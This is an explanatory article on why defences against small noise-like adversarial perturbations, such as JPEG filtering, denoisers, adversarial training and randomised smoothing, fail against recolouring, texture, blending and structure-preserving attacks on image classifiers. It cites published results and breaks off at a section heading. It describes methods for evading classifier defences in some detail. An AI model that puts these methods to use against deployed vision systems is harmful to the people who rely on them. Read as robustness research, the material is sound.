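# Why defences against noise-like adversarial perturbations fail on semantic and blended images

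## What noise-based defences assume about an attack

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories. An adversarial example is an input changed on purpose so that a model gets it wrong while people still judge it as before. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change that would push an image into a category of their choosing, and for every image they tried, they found one that people could hardly see. Researchers have since proposed many defences, and *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) collects 211 papers that propose distinct defences and link to code. Many defences assume that an attack adds something small and noise-like, which a defender can filter out or train against.

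A photograph of a red car on a grey street can be changed in these four ways and still show what anyone would call a car. A speckled version raises or lowers every colour value by a few levels out of 255, in a pattern computed from the network. It looks identical to the original, and the change shows up only under strong amplification, where it resembles television static. A recoloured version shifts all the hues until the car is green. A blended version mixes in a photograph of a frog at ten per cent strength, which leaves a faint ghost across the bonnet. In a repainted version, a generative model redraws the bodywork as brushed metal but keeps the outline. Each version is an adversarial example if a classifier that labelled the original correctly labels it "frog" or "ship".

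The perturbation is the pixel-by-pixel difference between the changed image and the original. In the speckled car, it looks like random noise. In the green car, it forms a picture, with large values on the bodywork and values close to zero on the road, because grey has no hue to change. In the blended car, it equals one tenth of the frog photograph minus one tenth of the car photograph.

Researchers usually require an attacker to keep the altered image within a fixed distance ε of the original. The set of all images within that distance is called a norm ball. Under the L-infinity distance, ε caps the largest change to any single colour value. Under L2, the Euclidean distance, it caps the square root of the summed squared changes, so the attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels slightly. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized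 Smoothing* that, with colour values running from 0 to 1, an L2 distance of 1.0 allows a change of 255 levels in one pixel, or of 8 levels in each of 1,000 pixels.

A common L-infinity limit lets each colour value change by about 8 levels, and the speckled car stays within it. Changing a red of (200, 30, 30) to a green of (30, 200, 30) moves two values by 170 levels each, about twenty times the limit. The image blended with ten per cent frog exceeds the limit wherever the two photographs differ by more than 80 levels. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) explain that defining attacks by such a limit rests on the assumption that small changes don't alter an image's true class, so any change in the model's answer must be a mistake.

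Attackers also differ in what they know. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds the adversarial example on a separate network of their own and then uses it on the target. The share of these examples that also fool the target ranges from a few per cent to almost all, according to Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs the attack with full knowledge of the defence. This is a much harder test than a standard attack on the bare classifier, because the attacker can target the defence's weak points.

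### How the defences work

Compression and filtering alter the image before it reaches the classifier and leave the classifier unchanged. Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, tried several such steps. JPEG compression discards small variations in pixel values. Cutting the colour depth to 3 bits does the same, because it leaves only 8 levels, about 36 apart, and for most pixels the rounding removes a shift of 8 in value. Total variation minimisation keeps a random subset of pixels and rebuilds an image that agrees with them while keeping the differences between neighbouring pixels small. Image quilting replaces every 5-by-5 patch with a close match from a library of a million patches cut from clean photographs.

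A learned denoiser does the same job with a trained network, which estimates the clean image behind an attacked one. An ordinary denoiser leaves a slight residue, and *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes how this residue grows from layer to layer until the classifier errs anyway. To address this, *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017) trains the denoiser to make the classifier's top-level outputs match those for the clean image, instead of training it to match the clean pixels.

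Purification passes the input through a generative model before classification. Earlier purifiers used generative adversarial networks and energy-based models, but diffusion models are now the usual choice (*Universal Adversarial Purification with DDIM Metric Loss for Stable Diffusion*, 2026). DiffPure, the best known of the diffusion purifiers, adds some noise to the image and then removes it with a pretrained diffusion model to bring the image back towards natural photographs (*Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, 2026).

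Noise augmentation is the simplest of the training methods: the defender adds random Gaussian noise to the training images, so that the model learns to ignore it. Adversarial training replaces the random noise with the worst noise available. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a contest between two optimisations:

minimise over θ: the average of ( max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) )

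Here θ is the network's weights, x an image, y its label and L the loss, a measure of error. S is the set of perturbations the attacker may use. For each training image, the inner step searches S for the perturbation δ that raises the loss most. It does this by repeatedly stepping uphill along the gradient, returning to S whenever a step leaves it. The outer step then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. The defence depends on the choice of S, which Mądry and colleagues set to an L-infinity ball. They named broader notions of perceptual similarity as a topic for future research.

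Randomised smoothing comes with a proof. The defender classifies many copies of the input, each with fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and takes the majority answer. If the leading class has probability p_A and the runner-up p_B, Cohen and colleagues proved that no perturbation with L2 length below

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can change the majority, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and a 90 to 10 split, R comes to 0.64. On ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, their classifiers kept a guaranteed accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5 and 12% at radius 3.0. They suggest that the large random noise "drowns out" the small adversarial one.

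### Why these designs were reasonable

The early attacks did look like noise. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced as a quick way to make adversarial examples, computes for each colour value whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss, and then moves every value by the full ε in that direction. Nothing in the recipe ties a pixel to its neighbours, so the result is speckle. Kurakin and colleagues report that many methods produce perturbations which look like high-frequency noise to a person, and that for this reason several groups turned to preprocessing and denoising. (Spatial frequency is how quickly brightness varies across an image: low for broad shapes, high for fine detail.)

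Evidence also suggested that the speckle was fragile. Szegedy and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to handwritten digits whose pixel values ran from 0 to 1. The digits became hardly readable, but a network still classified 51% of them correctly. Adversarial perturbations of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. The damage therefore came far more from the perturbation's exact arrangement than from its strength, so it was reasonable to hope that disturbing the arrangement would undo the damage. This partly worked. When Guo and colleagues averaged a classifier's answers over 30 random crops of each attacked image, it classified 40 to 60% of the images correctly, when the most they could expect was 76%. Their best defences stopped 60% of attacks by someone who knew the network but not the filter, and 90% of attacks by someone who knew neither.

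The observation behind these defences, that adversarial perturbations are high-frequency, was never quite exact. Kurakin and colleagues add in a footnote that the perturbations often have significant low-frequency components, which blurring reveals, and that the fine speckle may simply be the part people notice.

Small perturbations are still a problem, which is a fair reason to keep designing defences against them. *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Fu and Zhang, 2026) reviews defences for CLIP, a widely used model that matches images to text. Changing each pixel value by at most one level out of 255 can cut CLIP's accuracy on a set of food photographs from 83.9% to 0.7%, and the best defence in the comparison brings it back to 63.8%. *AMRM-Pure* (Dou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) refines the 2017 premise, basing a new purifier on the finding that adversarial noise distorts the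 relations between patches of an image.

### Noise-like, semantic, blended

A noise-like perturbation is small, and its values vary from pixel to pixel without forming anything that looks like a picture. A semantic attack changes a meaningful property such as colour, texture, shape or content, with no tight limit on how much the pixels change. A blended attack puts pixels, frequencies or features of a second image into the first. Any attack is structure-preserving if it keeps the outlines and layout by which a person recognises the original.

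Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, gave an early definition of the semantic type as an image that a person classifies the same way as the original but the model does not. Taken literally, this definition also covers the speckled car, but they further required the images to be smooth and natural-looking. To achieve this, they shifted hue and saturation uniformly across all pixels and left the brightness value unchanged. Because an object's outlines survive mostly in brightness, this method almost guarantees that the image keeps its structure.

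These categories overlap. *Natural Color Fool* (2022) describes an attack called tAdv that infuses the texture of another image into the target, which makes it both semantic and blended. A frog mixed in at three per cent strength can change no value by more than 7.65 levels, so it stays inside the usual norm ball even though the perturbation is a picture. Speckle can also hide a picture. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) reports that averaging the perturbations many different networks yield for the same image reveals recognisable shapes, in one case a frog. A perturbation's size is therefore separate from its resemblance to a picture, and treating them as the same causes a good deal of confusion.

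### The assumptions

Six assumptions do the work in these defences, though no single defence needs them all.

1. The harmful change is small. Rounding and compression erase small differences and keep large ones. Adversarial training and randomised smoothing write smallness into their terms, as the set S and the radius R.

2. Its spatial frequencies differ from those of a picture. A filter that smooths away fine variation can separate attack from content only if the two occupy different frequencies. Guo and colleagues justify total variation minimisation on the ground that adversarial perturbations tend to be "small and localized".

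3. Training on one disturbance protects against others. Noise augmentation needs this to be of any use against an attacker, and adversarial training needs it as soon as the attacker leaves S. There was early reason for doubt. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020), networks that had trained against L-infinity and L2 attacks kept 0.5% and 12.3% accuracy when the attacker could choose among five kinds of change, recolouring and spatial distortion among them.

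4. Inside the network the change looks like noise. Some defences clean the features a network computes instead of the image; Fu and Zhang list several for CLIP. A defender who smooths feature maps (the grids of activations that the channels of a layer produce) is counting on damage that is scattered and unorganised there.

5. The change makes the image unnatural. Quilting works if a library of real patches is unlikely to contain the structures found in attacked images, and a purifier works if the attacked image lies off the range of natural photographs. People do often notice the newer attacks. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, had 346 participants rate images from three colour attacks and three diffusion-based ones, and none of the six attacks passed as unmodified. It does not follow that a generative model would repair what those people noticed.

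6. The true label stays the same. Without this there is no error for a defence to correct, and the attack success rate, the share of attacked images on which the model gives a wrong answer or the one the attacker chose, loses its meaning. Within 8 levels hardly anyone would dispute it. At fifty per cent frog one might.

The defences rely on different assumptions in this list, so a single counterexample does not refute them all. The theorem behind randomised smoothing does not depend on a perturbation's frequency or naturalness. It holds for every perturbation shorter than R, so neither static nor a faint image of a frog below that length can change the majority vote. Cohen and colleagues proved that for any longer perturbation, some classifier with the same p_A and p_B changes its majority answer, so extending the guarantee in any direction requires more information about the network. Adversarial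 training is similar in principle, since its inner search covers all of S, including picture-like patterns. Total variation minimisation, by contrast, has no stated radius and depends entirely on the assumption that attacks consist of fine variation.

### Two ways to fail

An attacker who studies a defence may get round it while staying within the norm ball that the defender specified. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one year of ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, each under the limits its designers had stated. Attacks normally follow the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Seven of the defences appeared strong because, as a side effect, they left the attacker with a gradient that was missing, random or useless. For example, an attacker cannot differentiate through the filters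 of Guo and colleagues.

Athalye and colleagues found a simple way around the filters. They ran the image forward through the filter as usual, but treated the filter as if it did nothing when they computed the gradient. Such a filter returns an image close to its input, so the approximation is good enough for the attack to succeed over many steps. Accuracy under the filters fell to 0%. Six of the seven defences failed completely and one failed in part. The claims made for the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues held up, with accuracy at 47% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories.

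Defenders then began to run adaptive attacks on their own defences, with mixed results. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past thirteen further defences whose designers had tried this. By 2025, Carlini and colleagues reported that later analysis had shown over thirty peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective.

A defence can also fail while its claim remains true, because the input lies outside what it was designed to resist. Carlini and colleagues hold that if a defence claims to resist L2 changes up to 1.5, an attack outside that limit "is not a break of the defense", however useful it may be to know about. They concede that norm balls match real threats poorly. They argue that norm balls are still worth studying because a model that fails inside one will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers, although success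 inside it guarantees nothing outside it. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) evaluated existing defences against attacks that had not been used in training and found little robustness.

The two failures call for different evidence. Showing that a defence fails against the perturbations it was designed for requires an attack that adapts to the defence and stays within the stated limit. Defenders also have to test against adaptive attacks, because good results under random corruption are not evidence of robustness to an adversary who adapts, as *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) argues. To show that a defence does not extend to another kind of image, one needs only an image of that kind that a model gets wrong and some assurance that people still get it right.

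Semantic and blended attacks mostly expose this limit on what the defences cover, and they may need very little skill. Hosseini and Poovendran used no gradients. They tried up to 1,000 random colour shifts per image and stopped as soon as the classifier got the image wrong. A single random change of hue made an ordinary network misclassify more than 14% of the images. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, which had held up against Athalye's attacks, fell from 87.3% accuracy on the unmodified photographs to 8.4% on the recoloured ones.

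## Large changes that still look natural

The colour shifts that defeated the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues moved many pixel values by far more than 8 levels, yet people could still name the objects. The assumption that a harmful change is small combines the claim that a small change never alters what people see with the claim that a change which leaves the object recognisable must be small. A defence limited to a norm ball covers every change an attacker might use only if the second claim is true. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, argue that both claims are false.

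Sharif and colleagues took two attacked photographs from earlier work, a dog and a horse, that had been slightly rotated and shifted. The pictures look much like the originals. Of the 3,072 colour values in each image, at least 3,010 had changed, some by 0.87 or more on a scale from 0 to 1. The L2 distance was at least 15.8, where the largest possible is 55.4. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) points out that networks hardened against L-infinity changes remain vulnerable to such small rotations and shifts. Sharif and colleagues also ran online studies with 399 people to test whether people still recognise an image after a small change. When they altered about 4% of the pixels in images of handwritten digits, choosing the pixels to mislead people too, participants named the original digit only 3% of the time.

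### What pixel distance measures

L-infinity and L2 distances don't depend on which pixels are neighbours. Raising the red value of every pixel in a 224 by 224 photograph by 20 levels out of 255 makes the picture slightly warmer, at an L-infinity distance of 20/255 and an L2 distance of 17.6. Raising a random half of the red values by 20 levels and lowering the rest by 20 gives the same two distances. But this random edit changes about half of the differences between neighbouring pixels by 40 levels and covers the photograph in red grain, while the uniform shift preserves all of those differences.

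Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2020), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, measured this effect by showing people an attacked photograph and its original for three seconds and asking which one was realistic. A score of 0.5 means that viewers could not tell. Ordinary gradient-based noise with a largest change of 0.051 (13 levels) scored about 0.50, but the same noise enlarged to 0.347 scored 0.332. The paper's recoloured images scored between 0.437 and 0.476, although their largest changes were bigger still, at 0.425 to 0.489.

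This comparison slightly favours colour, because it matches the largest change but not the average change. On the normalised L2 measure, the enlarged noise measured 0.119 and the recolourings between 0.059 and 0.098. In the closest available match, noise at 0.118 scored 0.355 and a recolouring at 0.098 scored 0.437, so the gap is smaller but still there.

Switching to another norm causes similar problems with other images. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, found pairs of different handwritten digits that were closer together in L2 than a digit and a noisy copy of itself. One such pair, a 7 and a 9, was 3.21 apart. In L-infinity the same two digits are 0.996 apart, nearly the maximum, which is a good reason to prefer that norm for digits. But L-infinity handles colour changes poorly, as the red car and its green version show.

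### A 20% blend in numbers

Blending a photograph a with an unrelated picture b at strength λ gives the image (1 − λ)a + λb. The perturbation is therefore λ(b − a), and its length is λ times the distance between the two pictures.

Take a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels with values from 0 to 1. It has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. Assume, for illustration, that the two pictures differ by 0.35 in root-mean-square terms, and mix in 20% of the second:

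root-mean-square change = 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.07

L2 distance = 0.07 × √150,528 ≈ 0.07 × 388 ≈ 27

largest possible change = 0.2 × 1 = 51/255

Adversarial training on photographs of this size usually uses an L-infinity limit of 4/255 or 8/255. The blend breaks the 8/255 limit at every value where the two pictures differ by more than 40 levels, and the root-mean-square difference between them is 0.35, or 89 levels. Moving every value by the full 8 levels gives an L2 distance of 12.2 from the original, the largest the 8/255 limit allows. The blend is therefore more than twice as far from the original as any image used in training. Some attacks that use a second image do succeed within the 8/255 limit, such as AdvINN, which moves features of one image into another.

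The gap is wider for randomised smoothing. If the runner-up class gets all the votes that don't go to the leading class, the guaranteed radius simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(p), where p is the leading class's share. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and R is about 1.16. The blend is about 23 times that distance from the original image. This picture would have to be mixed in at a strength below 0.9% to fall within the guarantee.

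The proof explains what happens beyond R. Cohen and colleagues asked which classifier, among all those that would produce the same votes on the original image, is the easiest to fool with a given perturbation δ. The answer is one with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. As the image moves towards that boundary, the correct class's share of the votes falls from p to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

and it stays above one half exactly as long as ‖δ‖ is below σΦ⁻¹(p). For the blend, the expression in brackets is 2.3 − 54, or about −52, and the share is zero for all practical purposes. A real network need not have its boundary in that place. The blend therefore doesn't break the guarantee. At a distance of 27 the theorem simply gives no information, and the only way to learn whether the majority survives is to test it.

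A defender could try to extend the guarantee by adding more noise. At p = 0.99, a radius of 27 requires a σ of nearly 12, where the whole range from black to white is 1. Even much less noise reduces accuracy. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues report that accuracy on unmodified photographs fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 57% at 0.5 and 44% at 1.0. They also observe that more noise can be added to larger images before the content disappears, so σ can grow with resolution. That would help, but probably not enough. On a 32 by 32 image, the same blend has an L2 length of 3.9, still more than three times the radius of 1.16 that σ = 0.5 provides.

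### Moving pixels of equal value together

Blending requires a second image, but the structure-preserving attack introduced in *Structure Matters* (Peng, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) makes large changes using only the original. Under this attack, pixels of similar value must change together.

The attacker groups the pixels in each colour channel by value. CIFAR-10 images have 765 groups, 255 for each of three channels. All pixels in a group shift by the same amount, which can't exceed 20/255. The attacker computes how each shift affects the loss, adjusts the shifts to raise it, cuts back any that exceed the limit, and repeats this 20 times. The effect resembles adjusting the tone curves in a photo editor. Static is hard to produce this way because changing one pixel also changes every other pixel of the same value in that channel.

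Peng and colleagues compared this with projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack, at its usual limit of 8/255. PGD uses the same uphill search as adversarial training but moves every value independently. They judge the two sets of images about equally natural, and their samples are persuasive, but the rule is looser than its name suggests. With 255 groups, pixels at neighbouring levels can move 20 levels in opposite directions, which could put bands across a smooth sky. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they used two groups, dark and light, and a limit of 0.5. That limit allows black and white to become the same grey, which would erase the digit. They report that the digits stayed legible, so the attack evidently did not need to go that far.

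These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10 when the attacker had full access to the network. The combined attack applies the structured shifts and then adds PGD noise of at most 2/255.

| Network | No attack | PGD, 8/255 | Structure-preserving, 20/255 | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 95.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training | 87.3% | 45.9% | 42.8% | 35.1% |
| Randomised smoothing, σ = 1.0 | 84.0% | 19.7% | 22.8% | 14.0% |

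A limit two and a half times larger gained the attacker only three percentage points against adversarial training. The structured attack alone did slightly worse than PGD against smoothing. It also did slightly worse on MNIST, where it reduced accuracy to 14.8% and PGD reduced it to 11.5%, although a finer division into 255 groups brought accuracy down to 3.5%. The combined attack is the one that clearly improves on PGD, which suggests that the structured shift and the small noise exploit different weaknesses.

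The smoothing guarantee may also cover little in practice. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an L2 length of 1.74, and with σ = 1.0 the guarantee extends that far only when the leading class takes at least about 96% of the votes. At 20/255 the length can reach 4.35, which requires a share above 99.999%. Peng and colleagues report accuracy but not vote shares, so it is unclear how many images had a guarantee large enough to cover even the PGD attack.

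The attack did better as a transfer attack, in which Peng and colleagues built examples on one adversarially trained network and used them on another. The second network was 55.4% accurate on CIFAR-10, compared with 62.7% under PGD. The difference was much larger on MNIST, where the network was 57.6% accurate, compared with 97.8% under PGD.

They also tried to remove the weakness by training a network on the structured attack. When the attacker had full access, this network kept 42.1% accuracy against the structured attack, no better than the 42.8% kept by the network trained on PGD. Both did far better than ordinary training, which left accuracy near zero. The network trained on the structured attack was also much weaker against PGD, with 28.1% accuracy compared with 45.9% for the PGD-trained network. They used a faster, approximate form of adversarial training, so a full version might have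 done better.

### Colour, texture and facial attributes

The hue and saturation attack of Hosseini and Poovendran adjusts only two numbers, a hue shift and a saturation shift. It picks the hue shift at random from the start but widens the range of saturation shifts with each trial, so it tries less garish images first. The attack lowered an ordinary network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93.6% to 5.7%. It is much weaker when the attacker wants a particular wrong answer, succeeding 35.4% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 1.2% of the time when Bhattad and colleagues tried it on ImageNet.

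It often produces implausible colours, because a uniform shift that suits a car can turn the driver's face green. The value channel that it preserves is also a poor measure of brightness, since it records only the largest of the red, green and blue values. Pure yellow and pure blue have the same value, though yellow looks far lighter.

*ColorFool* (Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro, 2019) addressed both problems. It works in the Lab colour space, which has a separate channel for perceived lightness, and leaves that channel unchanged. A segmentation network divides the picture into regions. People keep their colours, while sky, water and vegetation may change only within ranges that look natural. Everything else, such as walls and curtains, can take any colour. The attacker tries random colours within these rules, starting with small shifts, until the classifier misclassifies the image.

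Combining adversarial training with a loss function that restricts the network's internal features cut the success rate of an iterated gradient attack on a CIFAR-10 network from 96.9% to 50.0%. The colour attack ColorFool succeeded 99.4% of the time without these defences and 99.9% with them. Colour attacks also succeeded more than 60% of the time after the attacked images went through colour-depth reduction, median filtering or JPEG compression, even with the most effective filter for each case.

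*Natural Color Fool* takes its colours from real photographs. The attacker identifies the objects in the picture, draws a plausible palette for each from a library, and computes a 3 by 3 matrix that maps the picture's colours onto the combined palette. A gradient search then adjusts the matrix slightly. In a transfer test on ImageNet photographs, a robust network that denoises its own features misclassified 60.1% of the recoloured images, against 19.8% of the originals. Two other defences did considerably better. Their error rates rose from about 2% on the originals to 23.5% for a denoiser trained on the classifier's top-level outputs and 26.0% for a defence that randomly resizes and pads the image. These two defences ran on their own classifiers rather than the one used with the simpler filters, so the classifiers may explain some of their better results.

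Bhattad and colleagues built one attack on colour and another on texture. The colour attack converts the photograph to greyscale and passes it to a network trained to colour greyscale pictures. The network also accepts hints, which are small patches of colour, and the attacker adjusts their colours and positions until the classifier gives the desired answer. To keep the colours realistic, so that roads stay grey for example, the attacker takes the starting hints from areas where the colouring network is confident of the colour. Taking hints from more of these areas makes the picture more faithful but the attack weaker. The texture attack finds a picture of the target class that resembles the victim image and nudges the victim's texture statistics towards those of that picture. Each attack made a network trained on ImageNet give the attacker's chosen answer on at least 98% of images.

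In *SemanticAdv*, Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2019) changed facial attributes, such as hair colour, glasses or an open mouth, to make a face-verification network mistake the person for somebody else. An image editor first produces a version of the portrait with the new attribute. The attacker then mixes the feature maps of the original and edited versions inside the editor, with a separate weight for every entry, and searches for weights that fool the verifier.

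The attack depends on those separate weights. When Qiu and colleagues used a single weight, in effect a slider from no glasses to glasses, the attack succeeded 0.08% of the time. With a weight for every entry, it succeeded on practically every face. So new glasses or blonde hair rarely fool the verifier by themselves. They give the attacker scope to make a detailed change tailored to the network, which makes the attack closer to ordinary gradient noise than its name implies.

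The attack still gets past defences that stop noise-like perturbations. An adversarially trained network kept 10% accuracy against it, compared with 46.7% against PGD. A detector that looks for inconsistencies between facial attributes flagged 8% of the attacked images. At the same setting it flagged 10% of genuine images, so it was of no use here. It did hardly better on ordinary noise, flagging 12% of those images. Content edits made with diffusion models go further and can redraw the object itself.

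### Whether the larger limit explains the results

One fair objection is that an attacker who is allowed larger changes should be expected to win. With an L-infinity limit of 0.5, an attacker can turn any photograph into a flat grey rectangle, which no classifier could label correctly. Under the rule of Carlini and colleagues, an attack that succeeds at 20/255 does not break a defence that claims robustness at 8/255.

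The objection has force, but these attackers also had much less freedom in how they changed an image. On a CIFAR-10 image, PGD adjusts 3,072 numbers and the structure-preserving attack adjusts 765. The hue and saturation attack adjusts only two, using random guesses instead of gradients. Yet the adversarially trained network classified 45.9% of images correctly under PGD and only 8.4% under the hue and saturation attack. A larger limit doesn't guarantee success either, since the structure-preserving attack at 20/255 did worse than PGD against smoothing.

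A better comparison would hold fixed how natural the images look to people and let the pixel distance vary. Bhattad and colleagues come closest to this, because they report viewers' scores alongside the results against defences. The table gives the share of attacked images still misclassified with each defence in place. Smoothing is a 2 by 2 spatial filter, and the last column gives results for an adversarially trained network that the attacker did not have access to.

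| Attack | Viewers' score | JPEG | 4-bit colour | 5-bit colour | Smoothing | Adversarial training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient noise | about 0.50 | 12.7% | 28.6% | 86.7% | 34.3% | 1.4% |
| Colour, most faithful | 0.476 | 38.2% | 36.6% | 67.1% | 31.7% | 10.0% |
| Colour, least faithful | 0.427 | 52.3% | 47.8% | 76.2% | 36.3% | 11.6% |
| Texture | 0.433 | 32.9% | 62.8% | 89.7% | 54.9% | 2.1% |

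The most faithful recolourings looked almost as real as the noisy images and survived JPEG compression three times as often, so their advantage can't be explained by viewers tolerating uglier pictures. However, the noise did better against 5-bit colour and spatial smoothing, and the adversarially trained network resisted about nine in ten of the recoloured images. Three-second realism scores are also a lenient test, since Fazlija and colleagues found that people notice colour attacks when asked whether an image has been modified.

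An attack's success rate also depends on how many attempts it gets. Qiu and colleagues made 17 versions of each face, one per attribute, and their per-person score counted a success if any of them worked, while the rival noise attack had only one version. In Hosseini and Poovendran's tests, one random hue shift fooled the ordinary network on just over 14% of images, and trying up to 1,000 random shifts fooled it on about 94%. The lower figure is closer to what a camera under odd lighting might cause, and the higher one is closer to what a patient attacker can do.

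Testing whether structure matters apart from size would also require running ordinary noise at the larger limit. If PGD at 20/255 defeated adversarial training more thoroughly than the structured attack did, then the structure would make the changes look natural but not make the attack stronger. Peng and colleagues report PGD results on CIFAR-10 only at its usual limit of 8/255, so their experiments leave this open.

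A fair test also lets the defender prepare for the kind of change used in the attack. Hosseini and Poovendran trained a network on random colour shifts and then attacked it with new ones. The training raised accuracy under attack from 5.7% to 69.1% and lowered accuracy on unmodified photographs by less than four points. They doubted that the network had learned anything more general and expected it to remain vulnerable to other semantic changes.

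## Why filters and denoisers keep picture-like changes

In the tests by Bhattad and colleagues, JPEG compression repaired far more of the noisy images than of the recoloured ones. Like most filters, JPEG relies on the attack differing from the picture in spatial frequency. Random speckle does differ, but a second photograph or a change of colour across a whole region mostly does not.

### Frequencies in photographs and in noise

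The Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of striped waves, from broad bands of light and dark down to stripes one pixel wide. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, so the broad, low-frequency waves have much more power (squared strength) than the fine, high-frequency ones. Field (1987), in *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties*, studied such regularities in scenes of trees, rocks and bushes to learn how efficiently the mammalian visual system might encode them.

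In typical photographs, power falls roughly as 1/f² with frequency f, so doubling the frequency cuts the power to about a quarter. Simoncelli (2005), in *Statistical Modeling of Photographic Images*, found an exponent slightly above 2 in street scenes from New York. He also gives a reason to expect a power law. If photographs have the same statistics after resizing, then stretching the frequency axis can only multiply the spectrum by a constant, and only power laws have this property.

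White noise, in which each pixel varies independently of its neighbours, has the same average power at every frequency. In an image 224 pixels wide, frequencies run up to 112 cycles across the width, and there are far more fine waves than broad ones. About 80% of white noise's power therefore lies above 56 cycles, compared with about 15% for a photograph that follows the 1/f² law exactly.

### The Wiener filter

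Suppose that at some frequency the clean image has average power S and the noise has average power N. A linear filter multiplies whatever it receives at that frequency by a fixed gain g. This introduces two errors: the filter loses a fraction 1 − g of the image and lets through a fraction g of the noise. If the noise is unrelated to the image, the average squared error is

(1 − g)²S + g²N

Setting the derivative with respect to g to zero gives −2(1 − g)S + 2gN = 0, and so

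g = S/(S + N)

This is the Wiener filter, which has the smallest average squared error of any linear filter. It is still a standard starting point. In *Denoising Images with Natural Scene Statistics*, Kothapalli and Olshausen (2026) base their introduction to denoising on this filter and the 1/f² law.

Let f₀ be the frequency at which image and noise have equal power. When S falls as 1/f² and N is constant, the gain is 1/(1 + (f/f₀)²). The middle column of the table uses f₀ = 28 cycles.

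| Frequency | Cycles across the image | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A quarter of f₀ | 7 | 0.94 |
| f₀ | 28 | 0.50 |
| Four times f₀ | 112 | 0.06 |

On a 224-pixel image, this filter leaves about 5% of the power of white noise and about 62% of the power of a 1/f² photograph. Losing that much of the photograph is worthwhile when the noise is heavy, and an f₀ of 28 cycles implies noise stronger than the photograph itself.

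Adversarial speckle is much weaker. Suppose a photograph's pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, and each value moves up or down at random by 8 levels out of 255. Even at 112 cycles, the photograph has almost eight times the power of the speckle, and the Wiener gain is 0.89. The filter with the smallest pixel error therefore leaves most of the speckle in place. To remove it, a defender has to smooth much more than minimizing pixel error would justify, which also removes fine detail from the photograph.

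### What a linear filter does to a blend

Any linear filter F, whether a Gaussian blur, a local average or the Wiener filter, satisfies

F((1 − λ)a + λb) = (1 − λ)F(a) + λF(b)

If a is the red car, b the frog and λ is 20%, the output is a filtered car with a filtered frog mixed in at 20%. The frog's share doesn't change because the filter multiplies both pictures by the same gain at each frequency. A recolouring that shifts red by 20 levels at every pixel has a frequency of zero, where an ordinary smoothing filter has a gain of 1, so the filter leaves the shift unchanged.

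Knowing the attack's spectrum would help a defender little. If we treat the frog as noise and assume that the two pictures are unrelated and have the same spectrum S, the car contributes 0.8² × S = 0.64S to the blend and the frog contributes 0.2² × S = 0.04S. The Wiener gain is then 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or 0.94, at every frequency, so the best linear filter would only lower the contrast of the entire blend by 6%. Such a filter would help just as little against an attack that swaps frequency bands between photographs, because the content added to each band also comes from a photograph.

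The spectrum also omits most of the information that makes a frog recognisable. It records the strength of each wave but not its phase, which is the position of its peaks. Simoncelli notes that scrambling the phases of a photograph completely destroys its appearance, and that random images drawn from the 1/f² model look like clouds. A filter based only on the spectrum treats a picture of a frog the same way as a cloud-like image with the same spectrum.

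The equation describes only the image, not the classifier's response to it. Blurring might remove the details a network uses to recognise frogs but keep those it uses to recognise cars, or the reverse. In tests by Bhattad and colleagues, a small spatial filter worked about equally well against noisy and faithfully recoloured images, so the recolouring attack gained no advantage from being picture-like.

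### Filters that respond to content

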